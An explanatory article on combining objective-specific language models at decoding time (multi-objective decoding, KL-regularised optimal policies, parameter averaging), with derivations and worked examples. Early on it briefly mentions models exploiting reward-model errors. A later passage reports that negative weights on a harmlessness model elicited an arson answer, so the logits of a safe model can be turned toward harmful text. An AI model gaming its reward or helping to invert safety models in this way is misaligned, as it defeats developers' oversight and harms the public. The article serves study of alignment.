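# Balancing several alignment objectives at generation time: combining objective-specific models and choosing worst-case preference weights

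## Background: one language model and several objectives

Multi-objective alignment means adjusting a language model so that its responses do well on several objectives at once. An objective is a quality that people want in a response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. Objectives often conflict. When a user asks a dangerous question, for example, the most helpful response is a complete answer, but the most harmless may be a refusal. People also disagree about how much each objective should count. Developers can set the balance during training or leave it open until the model generates text. Methods that leave it open combine several models, or one model and several scorers, at generation time, and they need a weight for each objective. Some take the weights from the user, and others compute weights that protect whichever objective is doing worst. All these methods build on one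 formula from single-objective alignment.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The software then picks the next token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special end token.

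These next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes it as a product. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

π(y|x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1)).

The symbol π stands for the policy, the usual name for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

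### Aligning the model to one objective

To align a model to an objective, developers need a way to measure it. They usually show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x,y), for a finished response y to a prompt x. Training fits the rewards so that an annotator prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response whose reward is one point higher then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Lambert notes that only differences in reward matter, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the predictions.

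Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why training a language model only to maximise average reward fails. The policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, and researchers have seen milder versions of it, as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Real reward models are also far from perfect. In two influential projects that the paper cites, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. A model trained hard to maximise reward can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

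Developers therefore start from a reference model, π_ref, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when π favours responses that π_ref almost never gives. Training then maximises

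average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also justifies the penalty as a way to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate.

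### The formula for the best policy

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward. Z(x) only makes the resulting probabilities sum to one, so many authors drop it and write that π\*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

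Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both give the proof, which is short. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Put this expression for r into the training objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the only way to raise the right-hand side is to shrink the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π\*. The maximum value of the objective is therefore β log Z(x), which also appears in the calculation of worst-case weights.

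Z(x) cancels when two responses are compared, so the ratio of their probabilities under π\* is their ratio under π_ref times exp((r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))/β). A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, 7.4 when β = 0.5 and 1.6 when β = 2. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π\* as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π\* as the posterior.

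The expression for r in the proof recovers the reward from the probabilities of an aligned model and its reference model, up to the term β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy. A method can therefore use the rewards without the reward models, as long as it has the aligned models and their reference model.

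Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses of a hundred tokens each. Developers can instead approximate π\* by training a model, or by keeping the reference model unchanged and changing how it generates text. Korbak and colleagues treat these as two ways of approximating the same target. A trained model only comes near π\*, so results that assume exact optimality hold for real models to the extent that their training got close.

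Some papers put the weight on the reward instead of the KL divergence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, maximise λ times the expected reward minus the KL divergence. This is the objective above divided by β, with λ = 1/β, so a large λ means a weak penalty and the exponential factor becomes exp(λ r(x,y)).

### Several rewards, and weights between them

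With M objectives there are M reward models, r_1 to r_M. The standard way to reduce them to one number is a weighted sum,

r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + … + w_M r_M(x,y),

in which the preference weights w_1 to w_M are non-negative and add up to one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, let each such vector of weights represent the preferences of a different kind of user. The weighted sum is itself an ordinary reward, so the formula applies to it unchanged:

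π_w(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( (w_1 r_1(x,y) + … + w_M r_M(x,y)) / β ).

This is the policy that a user with weights w should ideally get.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how the weights change one model's answer when it is asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others, and described hunting as exciting. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Suppose two reward models score these three responses as follows.

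| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain list | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| B: list with advice | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C: refusal | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

The first weight in each pair belongs to helpfulness. Response A has the highest weighted sum when that weight is above about 0.71, C when it is below 0.25, and B in between. With the KL penalty, the best policy shifts gradually between these responses as the weight changes. If the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the weights are equal, the best policy produces them with probabilities of 39%, 49% and 12% at β = 2, and 8%, 91% and 1% at β = 0.5.

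None of the three responses beats another on both scores, so switching between any two gains on one objective and loses on the other. Trade-offs of this kind make up the Pareto front, the set of options where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth response with scores of 6 and 6 would lie off the front, because B is better on both. In practice, researchers draw the front for policies instead of single responses. They run a method at many weight settings, plot the average rewards at each, and compare how far out the resulting curves lie. Any option that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is on the front, since an option that was better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a larger sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero, because the objective with that weight might still be able to improve without making another worse.

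### Why not train one model for each setting

The direct way to obtain π_w is to fix the weights and train on the weighted sum. The resulting model fits only those weights, so each new set of weights requires another training run and another copy of the model. Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, varying the weights in steps of one tenth. The eleven runs took 102 hours of computing time on an A100 graphics processor, a little over nine hours each.

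The number of possible weight settings grows steeply with the number of objectives. In steps of one tenth, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. At nine processor hours a run, covering all 1,001 would take more than 9,000 processor hours. A coarser grid would need fewer runs but would serve many users badly. Shi and colleagues point out that developers can list the objectives, which in practice often number fewer than five, but cannot list every user's preferences in advance.

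One approach is to train a separate model for each objective and average the models' parameters in proportion to the weights, as *Rewarded soups* (2023) does. Another is to train one model on many different weightings and state the desired one in the prompt. Lee and colleagues do this with a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." In their own comparison, training this single model took 9 processor hours, compared with 18.5 for training two models to average. A third approach is to combine the objectives at generation time, either by merging the next-token probabilities of objective-specific models, as Shi and colleagues do, or by steering one unchanged model with a separate scorer for each objective, as Son and colleagues do.

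Large developers face a related problem when they want one model with many skills, and several now solve it with more training. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains specialist models and then trains one final model to imitate them. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. This works well for a product with one fixed character, but it does not help a user who later wants a different balance unless someone also trains the final model to respond to stated weights.

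Combining objectives at generation time keeps the balance between them adjustable, but a person or an algorithm must still choose the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, doubt that users can do this well. For example, few people asking for advice on a sensitive political topic could say how much weight honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each get. Son and colleagues instead compute worst-case weights without asking the user. These are the weights under which even the best available policy scores lowest. The two questions are therefore how to combine separate models or scorers, token by token, so that the text comes close to what π_w would have produced, and which weights w to use.

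## Combining objective-specific models by multiplying their next-token probabilities

A developer can recover the reward from an aligned model and its reference model, and can therefore combine objective-specific models without the reward models or further training. Shi and colleagues do this with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which runs every objective-specific model on the same text, raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and chooses the next token from the product.

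### From a weighted sum of rewards to a product of models

Let π_1 to π_M be the objective-specific models. Assume for now that each is exactly the best policy for its own reward, and that all of them started from the same reference model with the same penalty strength β. The formula for the best policy, solved for the reward, then holds for each of them:

r_i(x,y) = β log( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z_i(x).

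Multiply each reward by its weight, add them up and divide by β:

r_w(x,y)/β = Σ_i w_i log( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + Σ_i w_i log Z_i(x).

The last sum is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The rest goes into the formula for π_w, where the exponential turns the sum of logarithms into a product:

π_w(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · Π_i ( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(w_i).

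Collecting the powers of π_ref leaves it with the exponent 1 − (w_1 + … + w_M). Since the weights add up to one, this exponent is zero and the reference model cancels:

π_w(y|x) is proportional to π_1(y|x)^(w_1) · … · π_M(y|x)^(w_M).

Nobody needs to load the reference model at generation time, although it still shapes the result through every π_i.

The three responses to the hunting question can be used to check this numerically. With the same reference probabilities as before and β = 2, the formula for the best policy gives the two objective-specific models below. The last two columns show the results of combining them with equal weights.

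| Response | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain list | 81% | 5% | 39% | 43% |
| B: list with advice | 18% | 34% | 49% | 26% |
| C: refusal | 1% | 61% | 12% | 31% |

The product column has the same 39%, 49% and 12% that came from putting the rewards into the formula directly.

With real text, nobody can add up the product over all possible responses, so MOD applies the same rule to one token at a time. The logarithm of a next-token probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to adding weighted logits. If h_i is the list of logits from model i, the combined next-token distribution is

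softmax( w_1 h_1 + … + w_M h_M ).

The models need a common vocabulary, so that the same position in each list stands for the same token.

Shi and colleagues take the most probable token from this distribution instead of sampling. They justify this by restating the goal as finding, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, the one that the reference model is most likely to give. The response with the largest product solves this problem when the threshold is its own reward. The product is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r_w(x,y)/β), so any response with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would have a larger product. The argument doesn't require the normalising constant, but it applies to the most probable whole response, which choosing the most probable token at each step may miss. To reduce that risk, the full algorithm can use beam search, which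 keeps several candidate texts at once.

The reference model stays in the formula if the exponents don't add up to one. For example, if two models each have an exponent of 1, the formula becomes π_1 π_2 / π_ref. This is the best policy for the sum of the two rewards, or equally for their average with the KL penalty halved. If each model was trained with a different strength β_i, the exponent of π_i becomes w_i β_i / β. Exponents can also be negative. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, Shi and colleagues got an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. Someone who can read the logits of a model trained to be harmless can therefore use it to help produce harmful text.

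Several earlier methods used the same arithmetic. In 1999, Geoffrey Hinton proposed multiplying the distributions of several models as a "product of experts". DExperts, a 2021 method for reducing toxic text, subtracts the logits of a model trained on toxic text from those of a model trained on non-toxic text, then adds the difference to the logits of the model it steers. Proxy-tuning (2024) fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to those of a large one. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mixes the logits of a reference model and one aligned model with weights 1 − γ and γ, which approximates retraining with a penalty of β/γ. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at γ = 0, a warning at γ = 1 and garbled warnings at γ = 10. The paper's appendix includes the product formula for several rewards,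 which Shi and colleagues then developed and tested. Mixing two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation, so *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the mixture.

### Why multiplying differs from averaging

Averaging the models' probabilities for whole responses, instead of multiplying them, amounts to picking one model at random, with probability w_i, and letting it write the entire response. In the table above, the average favours the plain list and the refusal, and gives only 26% probability to the response that does well on both objectives. The mean weighted reward is 5.7 under averaging and 6.2 under the product.

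The same thing happens with single tokens. Suppose a reply can begin with "Sure", "Before" or "Sorry". The helpfulness model gives these tokens probabilities of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and the harmlessness model gives them (0.05, 0.35, 0.60). At equal weights, the product is √(0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17 for "Sure", 0.35 for "Before" and 0.17 for "Sorry". Dividing by their sum gives about (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). Averaging the probabilities instead gives (0.325, 0.35, 0.325), which is nearly even. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.8 changes the product's normalized probabilities to about (0.46, 0.44, 0.10).

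Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the difference in terms of distance. The product is the distribution π that minimises Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i), while the average minimises Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ π). The divergence KL(π ‖ π_i) is large when π often gives text that π_i almost never gives, so the product keeps to text that every model finds reasonably likely. One model can nearly rule out a token by giving it a probability close to zero. The divergence KL(π_i ‖ π) is large when π leaves out text that π_i often gives, so the average covers everything that any of the models would produce. The result for the product follows in one line from the definition of the KL divergence:

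Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π_w) − log Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i).

Only the first term on the right depends on π, and it reaches zero when π = π_w.

Chan and colleagues also compared the two rules in practice. They combined either two different models or one model under two prompts, using language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included database queries, school mathematics, sorting words and writing structured data. The product and a related rule, which takes the lowest of the models' probabilities, usually beat the better of the two models or prompts, except on multiple-choice questions. Averaging whole-response probabilities cannot do this, since its expected accuracy is the average of the models' accuracies. The results support combining models by agreement in general, but they don't test whether MOD balances human preferences well, because the tasks all had right and wrong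 answers and the models had not been aligned to separate objectives from one reference model.

### Penalties other than the KL divergence

The derivation of MOD needs a penalty that lets one recover the reward from the best policy. The KL divergence is only one such penalty. It belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

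where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence. Some developers prefer other choices of f because, in experiments that Shi and colleagues cite, they led to more varied responses.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the reward minus the penalty. The net benefit of extra probability must therefore be the same for every response:

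r(x,y) − β f′( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = c(x),

where f′ is the derivative of f and c(x) depends only on the prompt. This equation gives the reward of each response from its probability. If f′ has an inverse, written g, it also gives the probability from the reward. Repeating the earlier steps with this equation leads to the general formula of Shi and colleagues:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · g( Σ_i w_i f′( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − Z(x) ).

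Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the KL divergence, g is an exponential, so Z(x) becomes a common factor and the formula reduces to the product. With most other penalties, Z(x) stays inside g and affects some responses more than others, but MOD still drops it. Shi and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring response still solves the threshold problem described above, though the scores are no longer exactly proportional to the best policy's probabilities.

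Each penalty leads to its own rule for merging models. The last column applies that rule to the example of "Sure", "Before" and "Sorry" at equal weights.

| Penalty used in training | f(u) | Score of a response or token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | u log u | Π_i π_i^(w_i) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2 + 2u − 4√u | ( Σ_i w_i / √π_i )^(−2) | 0.20, 0.59, 0.20 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −log u | 1 / Σ_i ( w_i / π_i ) | 0.17, 0.65, 0.17 |

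All three rules favour agreement among the models, and the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) does so most strongly. During generation under the product rule, the probability of the text so far is a common factor for all candidate tokens, so it cancels. It remains under the other two rules, where a model that assigned the earlier text a low probability has more influence on the next token.

The derivation works only for some choices of f. Shi and colleagues call f a barrier function if f′ has no finite value at zero. For the KL divergence, f′(u) = log u + 1, which falls without limit as u approaches zero. Reducing a response's probability to zero would then add more to the divergence penalty than it could gain in reward, so the best policy never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model can produce. A strong-barrier function is a barrier function that is also continuously differentiable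 and strongly convex. The derivation relies on strong convexity, which makes f′ strictly increasing, so each value of f′ corresponds to only one ratio of probabilities.

Total variation, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, and the chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², are not barrier functions. Under the chi-squared divergence, f′(0) is −2, so a large enough gap in reward reduces a response's probability to zero. Responses with zero probability can have very different rewards, so the policy's probabilities no longer show which is better.

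Theorem 3 of Shi and colleagues turns this into an impossibility result. Take any method that sees only the reference model, the objective-specific models and the weights. If f is not a barrier function and there are at least four possible responses, then for any number C there are rewards for which the method's average weighted reward falls short of another policy's by at least C. Their example uses no penalty at all, which is the case f = 0:

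| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y_2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model trained on reward 1 always gives y_1, and the model trained on reward 2 always gives y_2. At equal weights, the best response is y_4. Swapping the rewards of y_3 and y_4 makes y_3 the best response but leaves both models unchanged, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the models alone. With a KL penalty, both models would give the better of y_3 and y_4 a higher probability. The theorem is about worst cases with large rewards. If the rewards differ little compared with β, a chi-squared penalty may leave every response with some probability, and the rewards remain recoverable.

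### When the trained models are not optimal

Training never reaches the best policy exactly. Let p_i be the true best policy for reward i and π_i the model that training actually produced. Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues bounds the resulting loss under two conditions:

- For every prompt and response, log π_i(y|x) differs from log p_i(y|x) by at most L.
- KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are at most C for every prompt.

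Then

V\* − V ≤ 2 exp(C) L,

where V is the value of the product of the trained models and V\* is the highest possible value. The value here is the average reward minus the KL penalty, all divided by β, so in units of reward the loss is at most 2β exp(C) L. Neither the weights nor the number of objectives appears in the bound.

The factor exp(C) in this bound is avoidable. With L = 0.1, meaning that every response has a probability within about 10% of the right one, the bound is 0.54 if C = 1 but almost 30 if C = 5, which would make MOD seem unreliable once the models have moved far from the reference model. But if each log π_i is within L of log p_i, the weighted sum of the log π_i is within L of the weighted sum of the log p_i, because the weights add up to one. The normalising constants of the two products then differ by a factor of at most exp(L), so the logarithms of the two finished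 policies differ by at most 2L on every response. The KL divergence between the policies, which is exactly V\* − V, is therefore at most 2L, however large C is.

L is the demanding part because it has to cover every response, including ones not seen in training. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a 1% error per token, always in the same direction, gives L ≈ 1 after a hundred tokens. Developers can't easily check how large L is because they don't know p_i. The theorem is also about the product of whole-response probabilities, but MOD doesn't generate text from that product.

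### Whole responses and single tokens

Multiplying the models at each token and multiplying them over whole responses give different results. Suppose two models both give the first tokens a and b a probability of 0.5. After a, one model continues with c 90% of the time and d 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. After b, the models agree completely. At equal weights, the whole-response product gives these scores:

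- ac: √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15
- ad: √(0.05 × 0.45) = 0.15
- all responses that start with b: 0.5

The total is 0.8, so the response should start with *a* with probability 0.30/0.8 = 0.375. The token-by-token rule uses only the first-token probabilities. Both models give *a* a probability of 0.5, so the rule also gives it 0.5.

In general, the correct probability of a token s is proportional to

Π_i π_i(s | text so far)^(w_i) · F(s), with F(s) = Σ_z Π_i π_i(z | text so far, s)^(w_i),

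where z runs over all ways of finishing the response after s. F(s) equals 1 if the models agree on everything that follows, and is smaller the more they disagree. In the example it is 0.6 after a and 1 after b. MOD leaves F out, so it treats every token as if the models would agree equally well later on. A token may be a good start for a very helpful response and also for a very harmless one, without being a good start for any response that is both. Each objective-specific model gives such a token a high probability, and the token-by-token rule overrates it. The error can grow with length: if F shrank by a factor of 0.6 at each of ten further tokens, it would end up at 0.006.

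Chan and colleagues show the effect with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each by both rules. Compared with the whole-response product, the token-by-token rule put too much probability on "a great guy", which starts with words that fit either prompt, and too little on "Carl Sagan". They also compared both sets of scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-response scores correlated with these probabilities at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090.

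This is a single pair of prompts, chosen to bring out the problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they mixed a reference model with one aligned model. They summarised Reddit posts at six penalty strengths, using both the token-by-token mixture and models retrained at each strength, and had another language model judge 1,000 summaries from each. The two approaches mostly scored alike. They also measured how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher probability, and on this measure the gap widened as γ rose above 1. However, their mixture involved only one reward, so there were no conflicts between objectives to test. The size of the error in MOD probably depends on how sharply the objectives conflict late in a response. Shi and colleagues list token-level decoding among the limitations of their method.

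### Sampling from the whole-response product

Beam search helps in the example above. If it keeps both a and b for one more step, it can switch to b if a continuation of b scores higher than 0.15, the score of every continuation of a. But beam search looks for the most probable response and doesn't produce samples with the right probabilities.

Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo sampling for that. The method generates many responses in parallel, called particles, and gives each a weight. At every step it extends each particle by a token, drawn for instance from the token-by-token product. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the token's unnormalised product score divided by the probability of drawing that token. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples by copying particles with high weights and discarding those with low ones.

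With 1,000 particles in the example, about 500 start with a and 500 with b. After a, the tokens c and d each have a product score of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and are each drawn with probability 0.5, so the weight of every particle that starts with a falls to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The particles that start with b keep a weight of 1. The total weights are about 300 for a and 500 for b, so a gets the correct share of 300/800 = 37.5%.

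The method approaches the whole-response product as the number of particles grows. Chan and colleagues used ten in their main experiments. For the product rule, closer approximations mostly came with higher accuracy on the tasks. But with ten particles, every model has to process ten partial responses. Particles also lose weight only once the models start to disagree, so if that happens hundreds of tokens into a response, all the surviving particles may share the same poor beginning. The method can also combine models with different vocabularies by working with bytes instead of tokens, though this takes more computation. Chan and colleagues did not test the method on dialogue or other open-ended writing, where most conflicts between alignment objectives arise.

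### An exact version for diffusion models

Another way to close the gap is to change what the models are trained for. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a neural network.

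The usual objective rewards the finished image, whereas Zhang and colleagues define an objective for each step. It scores a possible step z by Q(z), the average final reward if the pretrained model carries out the remaining steps, and subtracts a KL penalty for that step. The best policy at each step is then proportional to the pretrained model's probability times exp(Q(z)/β). Because Q is an average over a fixed model, the Q of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate Qs. The derivation of the product is therefore exact at every step. Under the usual objective, Q(z) is replaced by β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), which doesn't add up across objectives and so gives rise to the missing factor F.

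The product is also easy to compute. If model i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i² at a given step, the product is another normal distribution, with

1/σ_w² = Σ_i w_i/σ_i² and μ_w = σ_w² · Σ_i w_i μ_i/σ_i².

Models with a smaller variance pull the combined mean more strongly towards their own. For example, if two equally weighted models have means of 0.2 and 0.6 and variances of 1 and 4, respectively, the combined mean is 0.28, compared with a plain average of 0.4.

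Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make images match their prompts and another to make images attractive. On 25 test prompts such as "A blue colored apple", the pretrained model scored 0.22 for matching and −0.15 for attractiveness. The product of the two fine-tuned models at equal weights scored 0.61 and 0.26, while a model with their averaged parameters scored 0.38 and 0.04. Generating an image took 10.1 seconds with the product and 5.1 seconds with a single model.

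The rule is exact only for the step-level objective. For the usual objective, which concerns the finished image, it is an approximation, and an earlier method called DeRaDiff already used it as one. Zhang and colleagues trained their test models with an existing method that rewards the finished image, so their proof doesn't strictly cover their own experiment. The proof's central step comes from research on language models and doesn't depend on images. The token-by-token product would also be exact for language models trained to optimise the step-level objective, but standard alignment methods optimise the reward of the whole response.

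## How multi-model decoding compares with parameter averaging and retraining

MOD is meant to approximate the output of a model retrained on the weighted reward, but it relies on imperfectly trained models and a token-by-token shortcut. We can't determine from theory alone how much these approximations worsen the results, so researchers have compared MOD with retraining and with averaging the models' parameters, which needs less computation than MOD at generation time.

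### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

Rewarded soups starts from the same kind of objective-specific models as MOD. If θ_i is the list of all the parameters of model i, the method builds one new model with the parameters

θ_w = w_1 θ_1 + … + w_M θ_M

and generates text from it in the ordinary way. Running this model costs no more than running any one of the originals, however many objectives there are, and new weights require only a new average. But the parameters have to match one to one. The models therefore need the same architecture, and developers have to fine-tune them from the same starting model. MOD needs only a shared vocabulary.

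Parameter averaging and MOD give nearly the same results when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. If θ_i = θ_ref + δ_i and each δ_i is small, the logits change almost linearly with δ_i, so the averaged model's logits are close to w_1 h_1 + … + w_M h_M, which is what MOD uses. Shi and colleagues point out that the match is exact if the models differ only in a final linear layer. With larger changes, the effects of different layers interact, and the two methods' results diverge.

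In an artificial test, Shi and colleagues made parameter averaging perform clearly worse than MOD by changing one model's parameters without changing its behaviour. Language models contain attention layers, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones by multiplying the outputs of two matrices. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged, but averaging the original model with the sign-reversed copy cancels both matrices to zero. Shi and colleagues used two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and one for factuality. Averaging did about as well as MOD until they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model. Fine-tuning from the same model would hardly ever produce such a reversal, so the test mainly shows why averaging needs a common starting model.

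### Why averaging has no general guarantee

Rewarded soups rests on the assumption that, for any preference weights, some average of the objective-specific models' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward. Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues shows that for some combinations of network, rewards and weights, no average is optimal. Such combinations exist for the KL penalty, every penalty that is not a barrier function, and strong-barrier functions that meet a technical condition.

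The counterexample for the KL penalty has three possible responses and three objectives. Reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β = 1. Each model is a two-layer network in which the logit of a response is the product of one parameter from each layer. The model for objective i sets both parameters for response i to 1 and the rest to 0. This gives response i a logit of 1 and the others a logit of 0, which is the best policy for that objective.

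Averaging the three models in proportions λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 sets both parameters for response i to λ_i, so its logit becomes λ_i². If a user's weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has these numbers as its logits, up to a constant added to all three. Averaging would need proportions of at least 0, √(1/3) and √(2/3) to produce those logits. These add up to 1.39, but proportions must add up to 1. MOD adds the weighted logits directly and gets 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

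In this example, the averaged model is close to the best policy. If the models are averaged in proportion to the user's weights, the result gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with 23%, 32% and 45% under the best policy. The theorem shows that failures exist, but not that they are common or large in real language models.

Shi and colleagues add that even when a suitable average exists, its proportions may differ from the preference weights, so rewarded soups may pick the wrong average. Bone Soups, a 2025 variant, is meant to correct for this. It trains each model on a mixture of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and computes the proportions from the user's weights. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods with Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of reward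 space that lies below a front. Bone Soups raised it from the 8.79 of rewarded soups to 9.48 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and from 5.54 to 6.98 for humour and helpfulness. But on another dataset its front collapsed at some mixtures, including the 60/40 split that the Bone Soups paper recommends.

### The first experiments with MOD

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests in 2024 on LLaMA2-7B. They trained the objective-specific models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and used the same public reward models for both training and scoring. They generated text without beam search, so the results apply to the simplest version of MOD.

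The first task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Across eleven weight settings and 2,000 prompts, MOD's Pareto front lay mostly outside those of both parameter averaging and retraining. A perfectly retrained model would score at least as high as MOD on reward minus the KL penalty, so either the retrained models fell short of the optimum or MOD gained reward by moving further from the reference model.

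The second task, called Helpful Assistant, used conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD beat averaging on every pair of objectives, but retraining stayed ahead of MOD for harmlessness and humour. The paper's best-known result is a reported 12.8% improvement in overall reward over averaging when MOD combined all three objectives at equal weights. The table gives the scores behind this figure and those of the three models on their own.

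| Model or method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Parameter averaging, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8% improvement is an increase in reward from 0.39 to 0.44. The percentage means little because only differences in reward matter. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce the improvement to 3.6% without changing any differences.

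Shi and colleagues compared MOD with parameter averaging at ten settings in which all three weights were positive. MOD always scored higher on harmlessness and humour, and averaging always scored higher on helpfulness. MOD had the higher weighted sum at seven settings and averaging at three, including both settings that put more than half the weight on helpfulness. At equal weights, averaging's lowest score (0.22, for harmlessness) was higher than MOD's (0.15, for helpfulness).

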